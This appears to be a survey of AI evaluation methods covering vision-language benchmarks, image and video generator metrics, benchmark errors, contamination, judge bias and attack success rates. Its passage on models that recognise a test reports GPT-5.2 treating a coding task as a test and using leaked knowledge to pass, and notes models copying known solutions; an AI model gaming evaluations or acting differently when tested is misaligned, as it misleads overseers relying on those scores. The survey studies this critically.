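*HumanSightBench* tests visual skills with 2,876 short-answer questions. Three adults, working independently, had to answer each question correctly within 60 seconds, and they were allowed to zoom. Su and colleagues removed questions that could be answered from the text alone, and then those that were too easy for models. They ran eight VLMs three times on each question and counted the question as solved if any of a model's three answers was right (pass@3). The table shows three of the models.

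| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen 3.8 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising grids | 54.3% | 92.6% | 63.0% |
| Tracing lines | 28.0% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Recognising mirror images | 50.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Judging colour | 37.2% | 65.4% | 69.2% |
| Judging relative direction | 23.1% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% | 22.9% |
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% | 63.9% |

In an earlier round, before an update to the GPT-6 Astra results, there were 461 questions (16.0%) that no model solved, including 61.8% of the counting questions. A model can also answer correctly without finding the right place in the image. In one example, a model correctly counted entries in a table but pointed to the wrong cell as evidence.

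Some of the counting questions may be harder for people than the design implies. One asks how many rings match a particular colour, and the answer is 106. Counting them accurately within 60 seconds would be hard for anyone. The paper also reports no overall human score, and because easy questions were removed, the results do not estimate everyday error rates.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) tests inferences that people make from a scene, such as whether a car would fit a parking space or why someone stopped running for a bus. Reviewers kept 522 of 3,466 proposed tasks, and rejected any that a close-up of the image would immediately answer. People scored 93.1%, and the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%. Without the images and videos it scored 6.6%, so the questions do require them.

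The researchers sorted 8,573 failures by cause:

- Perception caused 53%. These were errors about something visible, such as a person's role, the direction someone was facing or the size of an object.
- Latent inference caused 41%. These were errors about something that the scene implies, such as an earlier event, a hidden quantity or a motive.
- Reasoning caused 5%. Here the model drew a wrong conclusion from facts it had right.

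The split between perception and inference errors depends on how one classifies missed visual cues, which make up 21% of all failures. They are included in the inference group, but counting them as perception errors would raise perception's share to 74%.

### What people get wrong

A human score also depends on how the researchers tested people. Kang and colleagues drew 960 questions from ten benchmarks and reduced each to two answer options. People scored 66.9% when they saw the image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, and 81.0% when they read the question first and had unlimited time to look. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and six beat the second; the best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 93.5%. A claim that a model is better than people therefore means little without the test conditions. Yet of 101 papers introducing visual benchmarks, 52 gave no human score and only one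 stated a time limit.

Each model correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most people got wrong even with unlimited time. For the 11 strongest models, 76% of these questions came from three benchmarks that involve small details in large images, including V*. People could not zoom in, which may explain many of their errors. They scored 60.6% on V*, compared with a published human score of 98.95%.

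Few questions were easy for people but hard for models. Of the 518 questions that at least 85% of people answered correctly, only two were missed by nine or more of the 11 strongest models. *HumanSightBench* contains many more such questions because its makers looked for them.

### Blurred, warped and flipped images

Saxena and colleagues applied 49 kinds of change to images from MMBench and MMMU-Pro. They applied 42 at three strengths and the other seven as on/off changes, which gave 133 conditions. The nine models in the main comparison had 4 to 30 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial VLMs.

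| Change to the image | Average loss on MMBench (points) |
|---|---|
| Strong darkening | 1.6 |
| Conversion to greyscale | 3.2 |
| Left-right mirroring | 6.9 |
| Slight "glass" blur, which rearranges nearby detail | 8.1 |
| Colour inversion | 10.1 |
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 |

Warping the image and resampling it to a larger size did the most damage, lowering some models' scores by up to 34 points. Noise and compression usually did less harm, though strong noise of one type lowered Gemma's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen models' scores by 5.1. Saxena and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that warping and resampling disturb the structure within patches, while darkening leaves it intact. Slight glass blur did more harm than strong glass blur, which their explanation does not obviously predict.

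Some of the losses may not be robustness failures. Mirroring swaps left and right, and inversion changes every colour, but the expected answers stayed the same. A model that correctly described the altered image could therefore lose marks.

Slight glass blur lowered the MMMU-Pro score by 5.5 points. That was a smaller drop than on MMBench, but it was nearly half of the visual gain, the points that images contributed on MMMU-Pro. A good score on clean images does not guarantee robustness. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study of 14 corruptions that found only a weak correlation between clean-image scores and robustness.

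### A structural weakness or a closing gap?

Different VLMs often fail in the same way, which suggests a weakness in how developers build or train them. When at least five models failed a task in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a median of 80% of them failed for the same reason. Tools helped with some errors but not others. Claude Opus 5's score on 388 of the tasks rose from 30.8% to 51.3% when it ran inside an agent program that let it re-examine the images. But there was almost no change in errors where a model mistook overlap in a flat picture for alignment in depth. These went from 102 to 101 across the four combinations of model and program tested.

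If the design of VLMs set a fixed limit, new releases would bring little improvement. Guo and colleagues' results show large gains within each of three model lines:

| Model line | Scores of successive versions |
|---|---|
| GPT Sol | 5.6: 30.0%; 6: 31.2%; 6.1: 46.6% |
| Claude Opus | 4.8: 23.5%; 5: 30.5%; 5.5: 44.6% |
| Gemini Flash | 3.5: 32.6%; 3.6: 31.9%; 3.7: 39.8%; 3.8: 41.6% |

These figures are better evidence of progress than the gains on *HumanSightBench*. Su and colleagues removed questions that some models found easy, which may have lowered those models' scores and made later models look better by comparison. They do not say which models they used to filter the questions.

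The gap appears to be closing quickly but unevenly. Not every release narrows it, and even models that have improved greatly in other areas are still weak at counting and judging depth. Neither benchmark includes GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon, which did very well on *Humanity's First Exam*, so the current gap may be smaller than these scores indicate.

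## Testing image and video generators

Testers cannot mark a generator against an answer key because countless pictures could satisfy the same request, whereas a question about a picture usually has one right answer. They also have to distinguish between quality (how real or attractive an image looks), faithfulness (whether it shows what the prompt asked for) and variety (how much the images differ from one another). A generator that returned the same superb photo every time for the prompt "a dog" would score well on quality and faithfulness but have no variety.

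A generator can improve on one property without improving on others. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) compares how well images from different generators train an object detector to find objects in real photos. Detectors trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, released in 2022, had an average precision of 11.9 out of 100. Those trained on images from Qwen-Image, released in 2025, scored 3.1, and those trained on real photos scored 20.2. One possible reason for Qwen-Image's low score is that its images lack variety.

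### Fréchet Inception Distance

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. It reflects quality and variety together but does not use the prompt. An older image-recognition network called Inception turns every image into 2,048 numbers, known as features. A program then calculates the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in each set (r for real, g for generated) and combines them:

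FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r^½ Σ_g Σ_r^½)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. With only one feature per image, the formula reduces to (μ_r − μ_g)² + (σ_r − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation. The second term penalizes generated images that vary less or more than the real ones. If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in the real images, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 in the generated ones, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2.

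Small samples inflate FID. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), one face generator has an FID of 11.65 with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images, and 5.30 with 50,000 of each. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* that for normally distributed features the worst-case bias is proportional to d²/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of generated images. Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that the bias also depends on the generator, so using the same n for every generator does not make the comparison fair.

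They extrapolate the FID to an infinite sample. In the simplest form of this method, a tester doubles the FID from 2n images and subtracts the FID from n images, which cancels any error proportional to 1/n. The face generator scored 11.65 with 5,000 images and 8.31 with 10,000, so the estimate is 2 × 8.31 − 11.65 = 4.97, close to the 5.14 it scored with the largest sample.

The choice of feature extractor also affects FID. Replacing one software library's copy of Inception with another's, which has different weights, lowered the face generator's FID from 5.30 to 3.69. FID computed with Inception is also a poor measure of the quality of the best current images. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared real photos from the validation set of ImageNet, a large photo collection, with its training set and got an FID of 1.68. Many recent generators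 score around 1.5 or less, although people can still tell their images from real ones. Yang, Geng and colleagues reached 0.72 by training a generator to minimise FID directly. Generators they trained with newer feature extractors produced better-looking images but had a worse FID.

*What FID Hides* (2026) reports a more extreme example. Adjusting the pixels of 512 images to match the features of real images produced an FID of 24.7, better than the 58.6 between two sets of real images, even though the adjusted images were unrecognisable.

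FID can also get worse as individual images get better. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different numbers of denoising steps. More steps raised its score from ImageReward, a model that predicts human preference, but also raised its FID against COCO, a collection of photos of everyday scenes. About two-thirds of the increase lay along a single direction in the features, which they linked to simpler composition. With more steps, the images tended more towards single subjects than cluttered scenes like COCO's. FID therefore partly measures how closely images resemble the reference photos the tester chose.

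### Checking an image against its prompt

The easiest test of an image's faithfulness to its prompt to run is an image-text similarity score. CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions, turns the image and the prompt into two lists of numbers, and CLIPScore is the cosine of the angle between them. It can show that an image has the wrong subject, but it is much less useful for details. For *LogicVal*, Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026) asked four generators for simple scenes of coloured shapes and marked every object in the results by hand. CLIPScore averaged 0.22 for both correct and incorrect images, and its ROC-AUC was between 0.46 and 0.57, about the level of guessing.

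Question-based checks split the prompt into elements and use a vision-language model (VLM) to answer a question about each one. For example, a generator given the prompt "three red cups left of a blue plate" might draw four red cups but get everything else right. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Question | Expected answer | Probability the VLM gives that answer |
|---|---|---|
| Are there cups? | Yes | 0.99 |
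| What colour are the cups? | Red | 0.98 |
| How many cups are there? | Three | 0.05 |
| Is there a plate? | Yes | 0.99 |
| What colour is the plate? | Blue | 0.97 |
| Are the cups left of the plate? | Yes | 0.90 |

Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, describe several ways to turn such answers into a score:

- TIFA is the share of questions with the expected answer, here 5/6 or 0.83.
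- Soft-TIFA averages the probabilities. The arithmetic mean is 0.81. The geometric mean, the sixth root of their product, is 0.59, because one low value pulls it down sharply.
- VQAScore skips the separate questions. It is the probability that the VLM answers yes when asked whether the image shows the full prompt.

A person would mark this image as wrong. The geometric mean comes closest to that judgment but is still too high. It averaged 44.6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, while people judged 31.0% of that generator's images to be completely right.

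How well these checks work depends on the generator. Kamath and colleagues found that the geometric mean had an ROC-AUC of 0.945 across images from eight generators of widely varying ability. Abraham and colleagues used an older VLM, GPT-4o, and looked at each generator separately. Their VLM-based scores had an ROC-AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 for two weak open-weight generators but only 0.54 to 0.68 for GPT-Image-2 and Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro). The weak generators left out or deformed objects, which a VLM can easily spot. The stronger ones made subtler errors, such as reversing left and right, that VLMs often miss in other images too.

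The wording of the question also affects the grade. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) checked images of "a non-wooden bench" by asking VLMs either whether the bench was wooden or whether it was non-wooden. The negative question lowered all eight VLMs' agreement with people, by up to 18.8 points on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

One solution is to give the VLM a smaller task. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) uses software to draw a box around each object, asks a VLM whether the boxes are right, and counts with an ordinary program. On 117 difficult questions, this raised agreement with people from 68.4% to 91.5%. The method drops a task if the boxes cannot be placed correctly. That happened more often with weaker generators, so dropping these tasks may inflate their scores.

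### GenEval and benchmark drift

GenEval, a 2023 benchmark of 553 short prompts, uses an object detector instead of a VLM. The detector finds the objects, CLIP identifies their colours, and a program works out their positions from the boxes around them. When the benchmark came out, its results matched human judgements on 83% of images. Kamath and colleagues later collected more than 23,000 human judgements to check whether GenEval was still accurate.

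| Generator | GenEval score | Images people judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

GenEval's error grew to 17.7 points, while papers typically report improvements of 2 or 3 points. It also ranks Qwen-Image above Gemini, whereas people ranked Gemini higher. The cause is a distribution shift between the images used to train GenEval's detector and the images it now grades. The detector was trained on COCO, where dining tables usually appear from above with chairs or people around them, and it failed to recognise a newer generator's picture of a table. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of 227 images that GenEval had rejected.

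GenEval also has little room left to measure further improvement. When the researchers expanded the prompts with extra detail, people judged at least 94.8% of the images from each of the four newest generators to be correct. Some developers adapt prompts to the grader. *Lens* (2026) includes instructions for rewriting each GenEval prompt so that the image is easy for GenEval to verify.

*GenEval 2* has harder prompts, with three to ten elements each. In the best human-judged result, Qwen-Image got 85.3% of elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. If each element had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of prompts would be completely right, so most of the gap comes from each prompt having several elements that could be wrong.

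Replacing detectors with VLMs does not prevent drift. Kamath and colleagues tested three VLMs from different dates and found that VQAScore matched human judgments less closely on images from generators newer than the VLM. Asking about separate elements reduced this problem. Up-to-date detectors can also do well. The detector-based grader in *NegT2IBench* matched human judgments about as closely as the best VLM did, although the researchers had tuned some of its settings on 140 of the 600 images in that comparison.

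### Preference arenas

Having people rate the outputs avoids an automatic grader's errors, but researchers have often done this on a small scale or not at all. *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) found that 17 of 37 earlier papers relied only on automatic measures. Many of those with human ratings used fewer than 100 samples per model.

Preference arenas collect votes from the public. Visitors see two images or videos for the same prompt and choose the better one, and the site converts the votes into ratings, usually on the Elo scale from chess. On that scale

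P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R is a model's rating. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning 64% of votes. The rating combines quality and faithfulness, and it does not show why voters preferred one image.

Hu and colleagues compared three arenas with their own test of 801 very difficult prompts, such as 23 dice that add up to 131. A strict score counts an image only if it meets every requirement. They also tested two language models that write a program to draw the image.

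| Model | Strict score (of 100) | Aesthetic score (of 10, rated by GPT-4.1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, writing code | 40.5 | 4.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, writing code | 37.5 | 4.61 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 23.9 | 5.08 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 15.1 | 4.62 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 14.9 | 5.51 |

Scores on the test correlated strongly with arena ratings overall, but Nano Banana Pro, the best image generator on the test, ranked only in the middle of the arena. Voters may care more about appearance than about details they would have to count. The prompts were selected for difficulty, so the low scores do not measure how well the generators handle ordinary requests.

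### Changing the seed or the prompt

A number called the seed sets a generator's starting noise. In *VisualPrompter* (2025), the average scores of two generators barely changed across five seeds and more than a thousand prompts. As with language models, individual prompts can succeed with one seed and fail with another even when the average is stable. Testers can measure this variation by generating several images per prompt with different seeds. *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models* (2025) proposes also testing the automatic metrics that score images, by checking whether their scores stay stable across seeds and tiny changes to an image's pixels.

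Results for reworded prompts depend on what the researchers measure. When Abraham and colleagues spelled out their logical conditions in more detail, GPT-Image-2's success rate rose only from 58% to 61%, and the other generators' rates hardly changed. *MetaLogic* (2025) compares pairs of images from logically equivalent prompts, such as "a cup and either a plate or a bowl" and "either a cup and a plate or a cup and a bowl". For Flux.dev and DALL-E 3, 52% to 86% of pairs did not match, depending on the logical rule. Two images from the same prompt can also fail to match, so these rates probably overstate the effect of wording.

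Rewriting prompts can help a lot when it adds information. GPT-5.6 Sol's rewrites raised GPT-Image-2.5's strict score on *GenOlympiad* from 14.9 to 33.0. On prompts that require a hidden calculation, the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8, presumably because the language model did the calculation first, but on spatial prompts it fell from 18.4 to 12.5. Rewrites by a less capable model made almost no difference overall.

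Negation is another weakness of generators. Elfatairy and colleagues tested 11 set-ups of open-weight generators on pairs of prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". The object had to appear in both cases, so a generator could not pass by leaving it out. Nine set-ups did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. For colours, average accuracy fell from 85.0% on positive prompts to 31.3% on negated ones. A generator that picked colours at random would usually avoid red, so naming a colour seems to make it appear even when the prompt forbids it. They cite earlier work that found generators drawing forbidden content in several languages, not only English.

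Counting errors account for much of GPT-Image-2's difficulty in *LogicVal*. Every prompt stated the total number of objects as well as a logical condition. When the researchers stopped requiring the right total, GPT-Image-2's success rate rose from 58% to 83%, while Gemini 3 Pro Image's rose from 85% to 89%. The researchers ran GPT-Image-2 at a low-quality setting, which may have lowered its scores. Combining conditions also made the task much harder. Gemini met a single condition 85% of the time, three together 48% and six together 20%, though the last two figures come from only 25 prompts each.

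Prompts that describe rare combinations test whether a generator can draw something its training images seldom showed. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) uses 20 such prompts with 50 seeds each, so one lucky image has little effect on the result. Other prompts can be harder than unusual ones. Nano Banana Pro scored 10.5 on the *GenOlympiad* prompts that need knowledge of the world, compared with 27.8 on those that contradict common sense, such as a losing team celebrating its defeat.

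### Video

A video can be bad even if every frame is excellent. The usual measure of video quality, Fréchet Video Distance (FVD), applies the FID formula to features from I3D, a network that recognises actions. Lee and Kim describe an experiment in which researchers applied either the same distortion to every frame of real videos or an equally strong distortion that changed from frame to frame, causing flicker. FVD barely penalised the flicker. Using features from a newer network, VideoMAE-v2, made the measure more sensitive to it.

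Physical plausibility needs separate tests, because a video can look sharp in every frame and still show a ball passing through a table. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) extends question-based checks to physics and compares them with detailed human judgements of videos from Sora 2, Veo 3, Wan 2.1 and Cosmos-Predict2.5. The first three ranked highly in a preference arena in March 2026, while Cosmos is designed to simulate the physical world. Each prompt has a real video that shows what should happen.

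*PVBench* (2026) relies less on VLM judgments and measures the objects in a video directly. Its 46 measures include whether objects persist over time, keep a consistent shape, move plausibly and obey conservation laws. These measurements make it easier to see what went wrong, but an error in tracking an object could look like an error in the video.

### Safety filters

Developers can filter requests before generation, for example by detecting sensitive words or rewriting the prompt. They can also check the finished image, which can catch harmful content that was not apparent from the prompt. *OVERT* (2025) gives the example of a checker for Stable Diffusion that masks sexual images.

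Testers need two sets of prompts to evaluate these filters, because a system that refused everything would get a perfect result on harmful requests alone. The first set contains harmful requests and measures how often the system produces an image it should have blocked. The second contains harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a medical illustration or a painting of a battle, and measures over-refusal, the share that the system wrongly blocks. Making a filter stricter usually reduces one error and increases the other, as with a detector's threshold, so *OVERT* evaluates the trade-off between safety and usefulness across many categories of content.

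## Errors in the tests themselves

Testers can run a model correctly and still report a misleading score. GenEval became less accurate over time because its grader could not reliably judge images from newer generators. The questions, the statistics or the claims based on the score can also be wrong.

### Wrong answer keys

*Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. The model's developers also audited 69,168 questions from Arabic benchmarks and removed 5.3% of them. The answer key was wrong in about half of those removed. Such errors matter most when testing strong models, because their real mistakes may be no more common than errors in the answer key.

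Errors in difficult questions are hard to find. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports that correcting Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, raised the scores of eight models by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics.

Coding benchmarks usually grade a model's code with hidden tests instead of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests look for a function called "get_annotation", but the task description never mentions that name, so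 a correct fix that uses another name fails. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model with no inside knowledge would therefore struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an AI-assisted review found 27.4% of the benchmark's tasks broken, and a review by engineers found 34.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. These estimates are compatible because some broken tasks are too easy rather than unsolvable, with tests that let incomplete fixes pass. Such tasks may help explain how the best models reached 80.3%. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' recorded changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds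 roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong keys using the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 questions. They model the chance that an answer matches the key as

P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1, so the chance moves from c for very weak models to d for very strong ones. The researchers fit the curve to each question twice, with d set to 1 and to 0. If 0 fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the key, which suggests that the key is wrong.

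GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong labels. It based this on several other models' opinions, so the figure partly measures agreement among AI systems. The method also cannot find a wrong label when strong models make the same mistake. Land and Bikel traced some errors to questions that later benchmarks had copied from older ones, including GSM8K.

### Leaked questions

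Contamination occurs when test questions or answers enter a model's training data. OpenAI tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on SWE-bench Verified, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures how much a leak raises scores by leaking answers on purpose. Each of its 2,048 small programming problems had four options, and the right one depended on a private fact that a model could not work out. Singh trained one copy of each model on the facts for half of the problems and another copy on the facts for the rest, so every problem had a result with the leak and one without. Accuracy without the leak was about 25%, the level of guessing, and the leak added 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points. Almost all of the gain remained when the problems were reworded. Each leaked record was repeated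 32 times in training, so these figures do not predict the effect of a single copy on the web.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they reworded leaked questions. They trained small models on text containing up to 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Scores barely moved with ten copies or fewer and jumped at about 100, but the gain vanished when they changed the wording or the numbers in the questions.

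The results probably disagree because the models learned different things. Schaeffer and colleagues' models, with at most 344 million parameters, memorised long solutions word for word. Singh's models, with 7 and 31 billion parameters, learned a short fact that still helped on reworded questions. A stable score on reworded questions is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked.

### Detecting a leak

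Anyone with the training data can search it for the test's text, but this works less well on paraphrases, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, and developers often keep the data secret. Other methods examine the model's behaviour:

- Dataset inference checks whether a model finds the test's text more predictable than similar text that it has never seen.
- CoDeC places other items from the same test before each item. These examples usually help a model predict unfamiliar text, but they can interfere with memorised text. The contamination score is the share of items on which they lower the model's confidence.

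Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested CoDeC and two forms of dataset inference on 25 models. Only 201 of 335 results were correct. Standard dataset inference raised false alarms when the comparison text was a different kind of text from the test. CoDeC gave similar scores to the parts of a dataset that a model had trained on and the parts it had not.

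These methods need the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services hide. *Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea behind CoDeC to use only the model's output. The method separated training data from newer text with an average ROC-AUC of 0.952 on 11 open models, although differences between older and newer text may have raised this score. On five leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the results were unreliable or unclear. A finding of "no contamination" therefore applies only to the auditor's method and level of access.

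Private questions offer better protection because they are much less likely to reach the training data. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* and kept the other 432 private. But outsiders have a harder time finding errors in private questions, and someone still has access to them. Most of FrontierMath is private, yet OpenAI, which funded it, has exclusive access to a subset.

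### AI graders and their biases

Even simple grading software can mark correct answers wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a widely used program gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of about 70%. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but rejects "4.00".

Free-form answers often need an AI judge. Its prompt may contain the question, the model's answer, a reference answer and rules about which differences to ignore, followed by a request for a yes or no. Kelly and colleagues used this method. Of the answers marked wrong, another AI model later flagged only 3% as possibly right. Without a reference answer, the judge usually compares two answers and picks the better one.

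A judge with position bias favours an answer because it comes first or second. Testers can detect this by swapping the answers and seeing whether the verdict changes. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), position bias has almost disappeared from the latest language-model judges, but all five of the 2026 judges tested had a bias related to length. Position bias seems more persistent in judges that also read images. In *MM-JudgeBias* (2026), many of these were still sensitive to order, and even more sensitive to length.

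Judges may also favor their own answers or those of related models. This bias is harder to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research that separates bias from answer quality by using tasks with checkable answers, where a judge that rates its own wrong answer above another model's right one is clearly biased.

To estimate a judge's error, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels on a sample of answers. Let q₁ be the share of right answers that it accepts and q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A model with true accuracy θ then gets an average measured score of

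p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025):

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose that model A is truly right 80% of the time and model B 78%. A 3% grading error can have very different effects:

| Grading error | Model A's score | Model B's score | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 78.0% | A by 2.0 points |
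| 3% of right and wrong answers, for both models | 78.2% | 76.3% | A by 1.9 |
| 3% of A's right answers only | 77.6% | 78.0% | B by 0.4 |
| 3% of A's right answers and 3% of B's wrong ones | 77.6% | 78.7% | B by 1.1 |

An error that affects both models equally hardly matters, but an unequal one can reverse the result, for example if A wrote its answers in a format that the judge often misread. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore advises against applying one correction to every model without justification. Correcting each model separately requires many human labels. With 200 human-labelled right answers per model, an estimated 3% error rate has a margin of about ±2.4 points, which is wider than the gap between A and B. With 3,000, the margin is ±0.6 points.

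### Error bars

Even with perfect grading, a score depends on which questions happened to be in the test. For an accuracy p on n independent questions, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

A model that scores 80% on 500 questions has a margin of error of ±3.5 points. If a second model scored 78% on a different 500 questions, the margin on the 2-point gap would be ±5.0. Testing both models on the same questions usually narrows the margin, because only questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the gap. If the first model alone were right on 20 questions and the second alone on 10, the margin would be ±2.1, still slightly too wide to establish that the first model is better.

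The formula overstates the evidence when questions are related. If the four questions in each of 136 families always had the same result, a test of 544 questions would contain only 136 independent results, and the true margin would be twice as wide as the one the formula gives. Kelly and colleagues resample whole families to allow for this. Singh does the same, and does not count a model's 16 answers to one problem as 16 separate problems.

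Running a test too few times adds another kind of uncertainty. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 30 problems, its score on a single run has a standard deviation of 7.3 points. Averaging 16 runs reduces this to 1.8 points. More runs do not show how the model would do on 30 different problems, and adding runs or questions does not correct a biased judge.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), for which 29 experts reviewed 445 mostly recent benchmarks, found that only 16.0% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

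### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a score supports claims about the ability the test is supposed to measure. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the benchmark papers they reviewed gave evidence for construct validity. Of the papers that defined the ability they tested, 47.8% used a contested definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Two reviewers rating the same paper agreed only moderately, so the percentages are approximate.

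Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, but its creators also present it as a way to study reasoning, which is a broader claim. A model can fail a question because it misreads the text or makes an arithmetic error, even if its logic is sound. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models submit an unevaluated expression for the grading program to calculate, so that arithmetic does not affect the score.

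Robustness tests have the same problem. The drop that Romanou and colleagues measured with quotation marks may partly reflect how well models follow formatting instructions.

One check is to compare tests with each other. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should produce related scores (convergent validity) and tests of different abilities should be distinguishable (discriminant validity). If two tests of robustness to rewording ranked the same models very differently, at least one would be a poor measure of robustness in general.

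### Attack success rates

Safety testers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack got the model to comply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why two published rates may not be comparable.

The requests may differ, and some may not be harmful at all. One published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the set's ten requests about political activity against OpenAI's policy. Complying with one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

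The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts give a 98% chance of at least one success. One study reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but it counted the best of 392 responses for its own method and only one response for the rival. This is like comparing one model's pass@392 with another's pass@1.

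Finally, studies may define success differently or use a judge that makes more mistakes on one model than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both truly fail on 50% of requests, with a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge's errors differ in kind:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes that the judge counts | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attempts that it wrongly counts as successes | 16% | 30% |
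| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe, although the two systems are equally vulnerable. A fair comparison needs the same requests and number of attempts for both, a clear definition of success, and a separate check of the judge's errors for each system.

### Models that recognise a test

A test also assumes that a model behaves as it would in ordinary use. A passage OpenAI published from GPT-5.2's written reasoning on a SWE-bench Verified task shows how this assumption can fail. The model recalled a setting from a later version of the software, although the task description did not explicitly require it, and wrote that "hidden tests will check new behavior". It had treated the task as a test and used leaked knowledge to help pass it.

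One passage cannot show how common this is, or whether models also behave more safely when they recognise a test. If they do, a low attack success rate would understate the risk in ordinary use. Testers could look for the effect by giving a model the same requests in an obvious test and in a realistic setting, then comparing how often it complies. Reading the model's reasoning can help, but a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

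## Detecting AI-generated images

A camera measures light with a sensor, while a generator calculates every pixel. The two processes leave different small-scale patterns in an image, most of them too faint for people to notice. Most image detectors are neural networks trained on both photographs and generated images. Such a network may use any difference between the two sets, including one that has nothing to do with generation, so it can do well on a test for the wrong reason.

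### Upsampling traces

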